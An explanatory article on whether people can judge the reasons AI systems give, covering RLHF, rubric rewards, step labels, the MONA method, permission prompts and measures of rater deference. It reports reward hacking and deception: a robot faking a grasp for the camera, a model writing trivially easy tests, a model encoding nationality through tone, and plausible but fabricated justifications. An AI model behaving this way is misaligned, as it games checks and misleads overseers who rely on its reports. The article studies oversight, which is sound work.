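# Can people judge the reasons that AI systems give for their answers?

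## What is a rater judging when an AI gives reasons?

Developers train large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly on human opinion. People compare a model's output with an alternative and mark the one they prefer, and developers adjust the model to produce more of what people preferred. A rater is anyone who scores, compares or approves AI outputs for training or supervision. Raters often get reasons along with the answer, and when they can't work out the answer themselves, they have to rely mostly on those reasons. It therefore matters a lot whether people can tell sound reasons from ones that are merely well written.

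### From ratings to training

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues scaled the method up to modern neural networks, using simulated robots and Atari games. They were interested in tasks where a person can recognise good behaviour without being able to demonstrate it. For example, it is hard to write a formula for a good backflip by a simulated robot, but anybody can watch two clips and pick the better one. Contractors compared pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds per pair.

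Having a person score every attempt would cost far too much. So the team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which clip the person would choose, and trained the robot against those predictions. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores that the reward model gives to two outputs, the predicted chance that the rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B))

Equal scores give a 50% chance that the rater picks A, and a one-point lead for A gives about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model's scores so that the predicted chances fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, since people make mistakes even on easy pairs. This allowance covers random mistakes but not ones that raters make consistently. If raters regularly pick the more confident of two answers, the reward model can't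 distinguish a preference for confidence from a preference for accuracy, and it learns to give confident answers higher scores.

OpenAI's researchers later applied the recipe to GPT-3, a general-purpose language model. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. The contractors first wrote example replies, which the team used to tune GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts. They then ranked the model's outputs on about 33,000 prompts, and the team fitted a reward model to the rankings. Finally, the language model replied to about 31,000 further prompts, and an algorithm adjusted it to favour replies that the reward model scored highly, with no person rating them. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The contractors preferred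 the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Ouyang and colleagues claimed only that the model now matched the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves, not human values at large.

RLHF is now one of several stages in training, according to Lambert (2025) in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, revised in September 2026. For mathematics and code, developers can reward a model whenever an automatic check confirms the answer, and AI systems now produce many of the ratings that people used to supply. Lambert thinks human preferences mainly shape style. But Anthropic still engages paid workers for "preference selection", among other tasks, according to its July 2026 system card for the model Claude Opus 5. If programs take over wherever they can check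 the answer, the judgements left to people will tend to be the ones that nobody can check easily.

A rater can also prefer one answer to another without thinking that either is right, because the task is to compare outputs. Lambert notes that a model can learn from a well-labelled comparison even when every answer in it is wrong.

### When the model knows more than the rater

The problem with rating what looks good was apparent from the start. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post on the same research, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it put its gripper between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to the rater to be holding it. The researchers could tell what the gripper was really doing, so they fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture to make depth easier to judge. A similar visual aid would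 not help a rater judge a legal opinion in a field they have never studied.

Bridgers (2024), in *Scalable Oversight*, a talk on her team's work at Google DeepMind, describes the worry that what models can produce keeps rising and will at some point pass what people can supervise. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task calls for. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces the phrase to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, who used it to mean making good use of a limited amount of human oversight. A company may have too many outputs for its raters, or outputs too hard for them. It can easily have both problems with AI agents that carry out long tasks on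 their own, since, as *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out, an agent may act faster than anyone can review its work and outside the reviewer's expertise. Here scalable oversight has Bowman's meaning, which concerns outputs that are too hard to judge.

Researchers have proposed remedies, such as having AI systems argue with each other in front of a human judge. *Comprehension Audits* reports that such protocols have made progress in limited scenarios, but that there is no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production.

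On at least one ordinary task, fact-checking, AI has already overtaken typical paid raters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked 475 people, who could search the web, to check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Individual raters got 75.1% right, a majority vote got 80.6%, and an AI fact-checker with a search engine got 87.7%. The comparison is a little hard on the people, because the researchers recruited them for general competence rather than fact-checking skill and counted "can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer. The correct labels also came from higher-quality human raters, so the result doesn't show that the AI is better than experts.

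### Answers, justifications and reasoning traces

In a hypothetical case, a user describes a patient with a painful, swollen calf and asks which of four causes is likeliest: a clot, a torn muscle, a ruptured cyst behind the knee or a skin infection. The model replies that it is a clot and gives three reasons: only one leg is swollen, the patient took a long flight two days ago, and there was no injury. An ultrasound scan would settle the matter, but the rater doesn't have one. In an experiment, the scan result would be the ground truth, the correct answer that the experimenters know and the rater doesn't.

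"A clot" on its own is a bare answer. The three reasons are a justification, meaning the reasons that an AI system shows a reader to support its answer. A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text that a model writes before it answers. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI says its reasoning models can produce a long internal chain of thought of this kind. For the swollen calf, the trace might be a page long, and the model might consider the cyst, dismiss it, and return to it after a remark about the knee. Users may see the whole trace, a summary, or nothing.

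Unlike a justification, a reasoning trace doesn't need a reader. But a trace also serves as a justification when a developer shows it to raters as a reason to trust the answer. A trace comes before the answer, but it didn't necessarily produce it.

### Four things to judge

Suppose the rater presses "approve" on the clot reply. The press could express any of four judgements.

A good rating could mean that the answer is correct and the patient has a clot. It could mean that the reasons support the answer, which requires them to be true of this patient and to make a clot more likely than the other three causes. It could mean that the reasons are faithful, meaning that they match what actually produced the answer. Or it could mean only that the text persuaded the rater.

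These usually occur together, so people rarely separate them. But any one of them can hold while the other three fail. Suppose the model chose "clot" because it was the first option in the list.

An AI's answer can be right even when its reasons are bad. For example, a model might correctly say that a scan shows a clot, but give as its reasons that the patient is left-handed, dislikes salt and was born in April. These reasons don't support the answer, they played no part in the model's choice, and no reader would find them convincing.

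Reasons can also support an answer without having the other properties. Suppose the model gives the original three reasons, all true and all pointing towards a clot, but the scan shows a ruptured cyst, which can look much the same from outside. The order of the options still determined the model's choice, and the model uses so many abbreviations in its reasons that the rater gives up on them.

An explanation can be faithful without being medically sound. Suppose a scan shows a cyst, but a model answers "clot" and explains that "clot" was the first and shortest option, and that it tends to pick options like that. The explanation describes perfectly how the model chose its answer, but it is medically worthless and would appall the rater.

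The last case worries people who work on oversight. The reply is fluent and assured, but it mentions recent surgery that the patient never had, cites a guideline that doesn't exist and misdescribes the usual signs of a clot. The scan shows a cyst, not a clot, and the order of the options determined the AI's answer. The rater, who isn't a doctor, finds it the most professional reply of the day.

Researchers have long distinguished plausible explanations from faithful ones. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, calls an explanation plausible if it seems logical and coherent to its audience, whether or not it is correct or reflects the model's process, and faithful if it represents that process accurately. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) describes language models' explanations of their own answers as highly plausible and questionably faithful. It attributes part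 of the high plausibility to how researchers measure it, often by how closely an explanation resembles one that a person wrote. The three original reasons for the clot would do well on that measure whatever the scan showed. Making an explanation more faithful also doesn't reliably make it more plausible. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that some explanations became more faithful and people also found them more helpful, but that for step-by-step reasoning the two need not improve together.

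How much an answer's support and its correctness can differ depends on the subject. In arithmetic, true premises and valid steps guarantee a correct result, so the only possible mismatch is a right answer with faulty working. In medicine, law or forecasting, good reasons sometimes lead to a wrong answer. If a rater approves a well-argued diagnosis of a clot but the scan shows a cyst, an experimenter would count the approval as false, even though the rater weighed the reasons well.

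The rater can judge some of the four properties more easily than others. The rater simply notices whether the text persuades. Checking support takes work, but the rater can do much of it from the text, for example by looking for a flight in the user's message. The rater usually has to infer correctness from the support, and a justification's verifiability is how far it allows that inference. The rater mostly can't judge faithfulness, because the three reasons don't show any effect of the order of the options. The training signal records only a preference between two outputs, so the reward model gets the same number from a rater who checked the flight as from one who liked the tone.

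### What would count as success

The claim that people can "meaningfully" judge AI reasons could mean at least three things, which differ a lot in difficulty. The easiest is that raters who see the reasons can tell right answers from wrong ones better than chance. A harder one is that they do better with the reasons than they would with the answer alone. The hardest is that they do better than they would by accepting every answer the model gives.

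In an invented example, an AI gives 100 replies like the one about the calf, and 80 are right. A coin toss judges 50 of them correctly, a rater who sees only the answers judges 70 correctly, and a rater who also sees the reasons judges 76 correctly. The reasons help, and both raters beat chance, but a rater who approved every reply without reading it would judge 80 correctly. Accepting an answer because the AI gave it, without assessing the reasons, is deference. The more often the model is right, the harder it is for a rater to do better than deference.

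But deference is flawed as supervision, because a rater who always defers catches none of the 20 wrong answers. The rater who scored 76 may have caught 12 of them while rejecting 16 right answers. Whether that is better than deferring depends on how much harm a missed error does.

People sometimes pass the hardest test, which is to do better with an AI's help than either they or the AI do alone. Bowman and colleagues gave participants difficult exam questions, and questions on a 5,000-word story with five minutes to answer, and let them consult an unreliable AI assistant. The assisted participants beat the assistant alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. But the trial was small, with 100 questions per task and five people on each. The researchers also excluded one person from each group, who had done far better unaided than the others and better than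 the model, because the design required people who knew less than the model. They didn't test justifications specifically, since participants could question the assistant however they liked. Results are worse across a much wider literature. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI systems together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

Human raters can be useful in some cases even when an AI is more accurate on average. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, a rater who adopted the AI checker's verdicts would have scored more than 12 points higher than the typical rater working alone. But on the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was lowest, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, while the human raters reached 71.3%. Using human verdicts for those sentences and the checker's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%,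 from 87.7% for the checker alone. The researchers chose the confidence cut-off because it gave about the best result on the study's own sentences, so the gain on new ones might be smaller.

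## How are AI reasons rated and approved in practice?

Developers usually ask raters which of two replies is better, how many stars a reply deserves, or whether it meets each item on a list. They seldom ask directly whether the AI's reasons are good. How closely raters read the reasons depends a lot on the form of the question.

### Choosing between two replies

In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees one prompt and two replies, each with whatever justification the model included, and marks the better one. Often only that choice is recorded. Raters may also rank several replies, and a ranking of four can be broken down into six pairwise choices. Developers then train a reward model on these choices.

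The usual formula for turning choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from the 1950s. It is the same formula that Christiano and colleagues used for their robots, rearranged to show that only the gap between the two scores matters:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

A reply that scores one point higher than another has a 1/(1 + 0.37), or 73%, chance of being preferred, whether the scores are 3 and 2 or 103 and 102. Only the difference between scores has meaning, so a one-point gap doesn't show whether both replies are excellent or both are dreadful.

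The gap depends on how consistently raters choose one reply, which may differ greatly from how much better that reply is. Suppose two replies differ only in their headings, and 99% of raters pick the tidier one. The formula predicts that result when the gap is about 4.6 points. In a second pair, one reply invents a past operation, but only 60% of raters pick the accurate reply because most people don't spot the invention. That gap is about 0.4 points. A reward model that fits both pairs rewards neat headings more than ten times as much as a truthful medical history. These numbers are invented, but *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) says that preference-based reward models tend to overfit superficial features such as length, formatting quirks and annotators' biases.

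### Scores and separate aspects

A rater can instead give each reply a number. Developers use these scores to compare models and sometimes as the reward in training. An overall score has much the same weakness as a pairwise choice, because a rater could give four stars for sound reasons or for pleasant prose. To tell these apart, researchers have tried asking raters about each aspect separately.

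In *ACORN*, Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues (2024) had 28 crowd workers rate 3,500 explanations of answers to commonsense questions. Five workers rated each explanation, giving it one to five stars overall and answering seven narrower questions. Six were about whether the explanation was well written, relevant and factually true, how much new information it gave, whether any of it was unnecessary, and whether it showed why one answer was better than the others. The other was about which answer the explanation supported. Raters can't answer that question without following the reasoning, and researchers can compare their response with the model's actual answer. Brassard and colleagues treat a mismatch as a sign that the explanation is unfaithful. A match is much weaker evidence that the explanation is faithful, since a model that picked an answer because it came first in the list can still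 write an explanation that supports that answer.

Aspects of an explanation are also hard to rate separately. Well-written explanations usually scored high on everything else too, so the team had a language model polish the wording of 500 explanations, without giving it any context that might help it improve the content. Otherwise, fluency could have been used to guess the other ratings.

Individual raters noticeably affected the results. When the researchers dropped one of the five raters at random, the majority verdicts of the remaining four had a correlation of 0.91 with the original verdicts, where 1 would be perfect. This somewhat overstates the agreement, because those four people had also voted in the original. The best language model's verdicts had an average correlation of 0.72 with the human majority, and models did worst at judging whether an explanation contained unnecessary information.

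The range of the scale also affects how closely human and model scores agree. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked 12 graduate students and six language models to score the same 150 items out of 5, out of 10 and out of 100. The average human score and the average model score agreed best on the 0–5 scale and worst on the 0–10 scale. Raters could use fractions, so they could have given equivalent scores on every scale, such as 3.5 out of 5 and 70 out of 100, and agreement would then have been the same on all three.

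It seems unwise to compare a score out of 5 from one experiment with a score out of 10 from another, but the study provides too little evidence to conclude that everyone should score out of 5. It measured agreement between people and models, and both could agree on a wrong score. The best scale also varied between the six sets of items, and the study used only 25 items from each.

### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of explicit criteria for judging a reply. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes analytic rubrics, which score separate dimensions such as accuracy and clarity, from atomic rubrics, which consist of yes-or-no items. In 2025 and 2026, researchers began using atomic rubrics as training rewards for open-ended tasks, where no program can check the answer.

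Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write a checklist of 7 to 20 items for each medical or scientific prompt, working from a reference answer. Items labelled essential had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and those about avoiding a known pitfall 0.9. A second language model then checked each reply against the list. The reward was the total weight of the items the reply met, divided by the total weight of all items.

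For the swollen calf, a rubric might include recommending an urgent scan (1.0), citing the swelling in one leg (0.7), citing the long flight (0.7), explaining what a clot is (0.3) and suggesting that the patient raise the leg (0.3). The weights add up to 3.0. A long reply that covers everything except the scan gets 2.0/3.0, or 0.67. A short reply that recommends the scan and cites the swelling gets 1.7/3.0, or 0.57, so it scores lower than the reply that leaves out the urgent advice.

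*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that training on sums of this kind can make a model's answers much worse. A small model's score on rubric items rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria held back from training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its reply to "My baby has a fever" ran to more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was not to bury the referral in verbose text. Another language model applied the physicians' criteria, and no clinician confirmed the fall in score.

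The researchers then grouped related items and gave a reply credit for a group only if it met every item in it. If the scan and the swelling form one group and the other three items form another, the short reply about the calf still scores 0.57, but the long one drops to 0.43. The researchers also added a clause to each group that cancels its credit if the reply has a serious fault. Together, these changes raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 36.8, still far below where the model started. Gunjal and colleagues had also found weighted sums brittle, and got better results overall by showing the checking model the whole rubric and asking for one mark out of ten.

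None of the raters in these training runs was a person. People contribute earlier, by writing criteria or reference answers, or by supplying preferences. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), for example, a model that writes rubrics earns a reward when its rubric gives the report people preferred a higher score than the one they rejected. If people preferred a report for its polish, a rubric that rewards polish earns the reward.

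The checking model may not weigh the argument as a whole either. The template in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives the judge the question, the reply and a single criterion, and asks for criteria that can be answered yes, part or no. The judge can confirm separately that a reply mentions the flight and that it mentions the swelling, but it won't consider whether the two together make a clot more likely than a cyst unless someone has written a criterion for that.

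Even experts who apply a rubric disagree quite often. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians of whether an AI reply to a health question met a single criterion. At least two physicians graded each case, and they split on 22.5% of cases. The physicians answered "met" 77% of the time, and two people answering at random in that proportion would have split on about 35% of cases. The physicians therefore agreed more often than chance would predict, but by less than one might hope given that they had a rubric.

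Differences between individual physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so a few unusually strict graders don't explain the disagreement. The choice of criterion accounted for 15.8%, and the rest depended on the particular case. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad replies and disagreed about borderline ones. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the health question more than doubled the odds of disagreement, whereas genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. Giving raters fuller information about the patient may therefore help more than rewording the criteria, though Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing information explained only about 3% of the variation.

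### Labels on each step

Under all the methods described so far, a correct answer can get the top rating even if the reasoning is faulty. Process supervision is meant to prevent this by having raters judge each step of the reasoning. The best-known collection of such judgments is PRM800K, which OpenAI released in 2023 with the paper *Let's Verify Step by Step*. It contains about 800,000 labels on the steps of a model's solutions to mathematics problems. Raters saw the problem and the solution step by step, and marked each step positive, negative or neutral, up to the first mistake. OpenAI used the labels to train a reward model that scores steps, then used it to pick the best of many attempted solutions.

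Labels like these take a lot of effort to produce, because somebody competent has to read every line, so later work has looked for ways to generate them automatically. In *Math-Shepherd* (2024), a model finishes the solution several times from a given step, and the step gets a good label if those attempts tend to reach the known correct answer. This takes much less human effort, but the label now records whether the step tends to lead to the right answer, not whether it looks sound to a reader, as in PRM800K. Chen and colleagues also list several recent methods that apply rubrics to the reasoning process.

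Checking each step of a solution can still miss a flaw in the overall method. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for correct answers that models had reached by guessing, searching or recalling a formula they should have derived. Their AI detector flagged between 8.2% and 44.1% of correct answers, depending on the model. These figures are rough because its judgments matched those of subject experts only about three-quarters of the time. Many of the flagged solutions may contain no false step. For example, a model can guess an answer and correctly show that it fits the conditions, but never rule out the alternatives.

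But some of these shortcuts are good reasons to believe an answer. One problem asked for six consecutive prime numbers whose product was a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tried runs of primes near that value until one had the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because the problem was meant to test number theory. Yet a whole number breaks down into primes in only one way, so a matching product proves the answer is correct. Raters should approve this solution if they are judging whether to believe the answer, but not if they are judging whether the model can do number theory, so they need to know which they are judging before they label anything.

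### Approval as the goal of training

In ordinary RLHF, a rater's approval is a proxy for something else, usually the quality of the answer. In 2014 Paul Christiano, who later led the work on learning from human preferences, suggested making approval itself the target. An approval-directed agent estimates how highly a particular person, the overseer, would rate each possible action after long thought, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. At chess, it would play the moves that the overseer considers good, even if it could find better ones. Christiano hoped this would make mistakes less harmful, because careless ratings would produce a mediocre agent, while a badly specified goal might produce one that works hard to achieve the wrong thing.

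For this to work, the ratings have to be graded finely enough to show how much worse one action is than another, not only which is best. In an example from Christiano, an agent thinks there is a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse, and assumes that the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so the agent drives across. But if the overseer would rate the detour 0.995 when the bridge is sound, because it takes only a few minutes longer, the detour's expected rating is just above 0.995 and the agent takes it.

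Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a related idea into a training method for agents that take several steps. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximise the reward now plus all the rewards expected later. MONA chooses it to maximise

reward for this step + the overseer's approval of this step

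and ignores whatever rewards come afterwards. The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. On the podcast AXRP (2025), David Lindner, one of the researchers, explained that the immediate reward mostly evaluates outcomes, so it is often zero while the agent is still planning, and the approval is mostly about the long-term impact of an intermediate action.

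In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training also rewarded the test-writing step when the code passed, so the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy. With MONA, the reward for writing tests depended only on the overseer's judgment of them, so the model gained nothing by making them easy. The MONA model's code scored lower on the model's own tests but higher on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back.

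The overseer's job is hard because they have to judge a step before seeing its results. In the safest version, the overseer judges whether the step would help them finish the task themselves. In a looser version, they estimate how useful the step would be if the agent carried on from there. Farquhar and colleagues expect the looser version to be right more often. They argue that evaluating a plan is easier than making one and carrying it out. That may well be true, but their experiments don't test it on people, because language models or computer code supplied all the approvals. A follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), builds approval from two trained models that predict intended and cheating behaviour.

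Letting the overseer see results defeats the purpose of approval. In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan. When the researchers based approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from the rewritten applications, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its rewrites.

MONA doesn't prevent single steps that look good but aren't, because the agent still gains when a rater thinks well of its next action. Developers could have the agent argue for each action before the overseer rates it, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that this can make single-step cheating more likely. They advise shrinking each step to the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately, which requires measuring the overseer's accuracy first. In a simple grid world, the method tolerated considerable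 noise in the approvals, although the agent then had to look a few steps ahead. A rater who consistently favors confident prose would be a harder test than noise.

MONA also limits what a system can do. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol partly through a move that baffled top players at the time but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have given that move a low rating. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, and present it as preparation for AI whose strategies people can no longer follow.

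### Permission before an action

People who use AI agents at work give a much simpler kind of approval. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code can show the user a command and wait for a yes or no before running it. They can also write out a plan and wait for the user to accept it before changing any files. The command or plan often comes with a short explanation. The user's answer decides whether the action goes ahead, whether or not anyone later uses that answer for training. Some tools also let the user grant standing permission for actions of the same type, so one judgment covers many actions that nobody has looked at yet.

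An agent that is freeing up disk space might ask to delete a folder called "old_backups", explaining that nobody has opened it for a year. The explanation may be true and still be a poor reason, because backups usually go unopened unless something is lost. The user needs to know whether other copies exist, which the prompt may not mention. Like the overseer in MONA, the user judges the action before seeing its outcome, but the user can't express degrees of doubt, so someone who is 60% sure presses the same "yes" as someone who is certain. A person who answers dozens of these prompts a day will also get tired of reading them.

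### Which methods make the rater read the reasons?

One way to compare the methods is to ask whether a rater could still fill in the form if the reasons were hidden. A rater could make a pairwise choice or give an overall score by judging the answers alone. A user could likewise approve or refuse a permission prompt by reading only the command.

How closely a rater must examine the reasons depends on the rubric item. A rater can check "says the cause is a clot" from the answer alone. "Cites the swelling in one leg" requires looking at the reasons, though searching for the word "swelling" would almost be enough. To score "explains why a clot is more likely than a ruptured cyst", the rater has to follow the argument, and two physicians might well disagree on this sort of item.

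People have to read a solution to label its steps, and read an explanation to say which answer it supports, so these methods come closest to recording a judgment of the reasons themselves. MONA is unusual because the overseer must think hard about the action, but the agent's own argument for it is optional and may do more harm than good.

Style can still sway people when the rating form makes them read the reasons, as the link between fluency and the other ratings in *ACORN* suggests. Step labels probably protect best against this, at least in mathematics, where a rater can often point to the line that fails. They suit other subjects less well. For example, "The patient had no injury, so a torn muscle is unlikely" is a reasonable step in a diagnosis, but it isn't valid or invalid the way a line of algebra is, so a rater who marks it positive is partly reporting how convincing it sounded.

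## How can we tell whether a rater is weighing the reasons or just trusting the model?

Accuracy alone can't show whether a rater is weighing the reasons, because a rater who approves every answer scores as well as the model. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that is right on 90% of questions. A rater who approves all of its answers also scores 90%.

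To tell whether raters are weighing the reasons or just trusting the model, researchers change the mix of right and wrong answers that raters see, or compare raters with someone who ignores the reasons.

### Catching a rater who defers

One way to tell is to plant an error in a sound reply and see whether raters notice it. For example, an experimenter could add to the reply about the swollen calf a mention of an operation that the patient never had. The experimenter then knows exactly what is wrong and where. But planted errors may be easier to find than the ones models make on their own. A rater can spot the invented operation by rereading the user's message, but needs medical knowledge to see that a model has misjudged which symptoms point to a clot.

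Researchers can also balance the questions so that half the answers are right and half are wrong. A rater who approves every answer then scores 50%. Consultancy experiments, in which one AI argues for an answer that the researchers assign to it, usually work this way. Balancing also gives researchers as many verdicts on wrong answers as on right ones, so they can measure raters' accuracy on both equally well.

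The drawback of a balanced experiment, as Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias*, is that it removes the temptation to just trust the model, which is what worries people about real supervision. Raters of a good model know that it is usually right, and this may stop them looking for errors. The researchers therefore told 192 people that a model was correct most of the time but not always, and chose questions so that the model's own answer was right on exactly three out of four. The questions had two options each and covered law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. People got 55% right on their own and 71% after talking to the model.

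Someone who always deferred to the model, adopting the answer it gave when the researchers asked it directly, would have scored 75%. The 16-point improvement could therefore have occurred even if people added nothing, on average, to the model's own answers.

Raters may also judge answers correctly from their own knowledge. A doctor could reject a diagnosis of a blood clot without reading the reasons given for it. To find out what the reasons contribute, researchers show some raters only the answer and others the answer with its justification, then compare their accuracy. The same person shouldn't see an item both ways, because they may remember their first verdict.

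### Supervising a model that knows more than you do

The experiments above measure single verdicts. Sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, tests whether people can supervise a model more capable than they are. The model must also be less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts then grade the result.

Bowman and colleagues illustrate the design with medical advice. People with no clinical training try to get a language model to give only sound advice, without consulting clinicians or medical textbooks. They might ask each question in many ways and keep only the answers that the model gives consistently and supports with reasonable evidence. When they are satisfied, clinicians compare the model with one that clinicians supervised. If the method fails, the researchers revise it and start again. The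 eventual aim is a method that non-experts can trust on the first attempt, because nobody could grade the results if the model outperformed every expert.

Bowman and colleagues simplified this for their own experiment. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. An answer key is far cheaper, but it doesn't show how much an expert could have got out of the same model. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) keeps the comparison with experts. A non-expert guides a model as it writes the requirements for a software product, and the question is how close the result comes to what expert supervision can achieve.

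Sandwiching works only if the participants lack knowledge that the model has. It also needs tasks on which experts clearly beat the model, and there are fewer of those as models improve.

### Better judgement or greater willingness to approve?

If raters approve more answers once the AI adds reasons, the reasons may have helped them tell right answers from wrong ones, or may just have made them readier to approve anything. Signal detection theory separates these effects, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI. Sensitivity is how well a rater tells right answers from wrong ones. The criterion is how much evidence a rater demands before approving an answer, so a rater with a lower criterion is readier to approve answers in general.

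Let H be the share of right answers that a rater approves, and F the share of wrong answers that the same rater approves. Then

sensitivity d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

criterion c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

where Z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. Z is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84%, about 2 for 98% and about −1 for 16%. A lower criterion means that the rater is readier to approve.

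Suppose a rater approves 84% of right answers and 16% of wrong ones. Sensitivity is 1 − (−1) = 2, and the criterion is 0. The AI then starts writing more polished reasons, and the rater approves 98% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. Sensitivity is still 2 − 0 = 2, but the criterion has fallen to −1. The rater is no better at telling right from wrong. Yet if the model is right 90% of the time, the rater's accuracy rises from 84% to 93%, even though the rater now approves half of the wrong answers. On a balanced set of questions, accuracy would fall from 84% to 74%.

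In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) found a shift of this kind in people. They showed 290 participants sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some participants worked alone. Others got a yes-or-no recommendation, with or without an explanation, from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation.

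The groups didn't differ significantly in accuracy or sensitivity. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say that the theme was present, and the shift was largest among those who also saw an explanation. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation needed about as much as those working alone. Participants who knew more about the task had better sensitivity, but their knowledge made no difference to how much evidence they needed. The study is only indirect evidence about approval, because it measured how readily people said "present", not how readily they agreed with the AI.

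The criterion can also move the other way. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested five language models as overseers, with no human overseers for comparison. In each of 19 tasks, an assistant recommended a restaurant that either met all of a user's requirements or broke exactly one. The overseer could always see the review that exposed the error. The researchers varied how thoroughly the assistant claimed to have checked its recommendation, from no account at all to an eight-step account. When the recommendation was wrong, the assistant falsely claimed in the eight-step account to have verified the broken requirement.

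The overseers caught at least 99% of the errors on average, however impressive the account. But the share of correct recommendations they rejected rose from 39% to 60%, and overall accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. Their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell correct recommendations from wrong ones, stayed at roughly 2.4 to 2.7. They had mostly become more suspicious rather than less able, which accuracy alone would not show. On the researchers' figures, asking for a detailed account would be worthwhile only if missing an error were about fifteen times as harmful as rejecting a correct recommendation.

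Much of the suspicion arose because, in one version of the task, the reviews didn't name the restaurant they described. About 60% of the wrongful rejections cited this problem. Adding the names reduced wrongful rejections considerably, though in three of the five models they still rose as the account became more detailed. For the other two, both versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, the added detail made little difference. The errors were so easy to find that the experiment can't show whether a persuasive account would hide a subtle error.

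### A score that deference can't inflate

Zhu and colleagues combine the balanced design and the answer-only condition in a single score, v_bal, short for balanced verifiability. A baseline rater first judges each answer without seeing the reasons. This sorts the answers into four cells, according to whether the answer is right and whether the baseline verdict was right:

- true positive (TP): a right answer that the baseline rater approved
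- false negative (FN): a right answer that the baseline rater rejected
- true negative (TN): a wrong answer that the baseline rater rejected
- false positive (FP): a wrong answer that the baseline rater approved

A rater then judges every answer with its justification. For each cell, v is the share of these new verdicts that are correct, and the score is the plain average:

v_bal = (v_TP + v_FN + v_TN + v_FP) / 4

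Each cell counts for a quarter, however few answers it contains. A good justification has to correct a mistake in the FN and FP cells and avoid causing one in the other two.

In the invented example from earlier, 80 of the 100 calf replies were right. The rater judged 70 correctly from the answers alone and 76 with the reasons. Those totals could break down as follows.

| Cell | Answers | Correct verdicts with reasons | Share correct | Share correct if the rater accepts everything |
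|---|---|---|---|---|
| TP | 60 | 54 | 0.9 | 1 |
| FN | 20 | 10 | 0.5 | 1 |
| TN | 10 | 9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| FP | 10 | 3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Overall | 100 | 76 | v_bal = 0.65 | v_bal = 0.5 |

The rater who accepts everything has the higher accuracy, 80% against 76%, but scores 0.5, the same as a coin toss. A rater who rejects everything also scores 0.5, as does one who ignores the reasons and repeats the baseline verdicts, which gives 1 in the TP and TN cells and 0 in the others.

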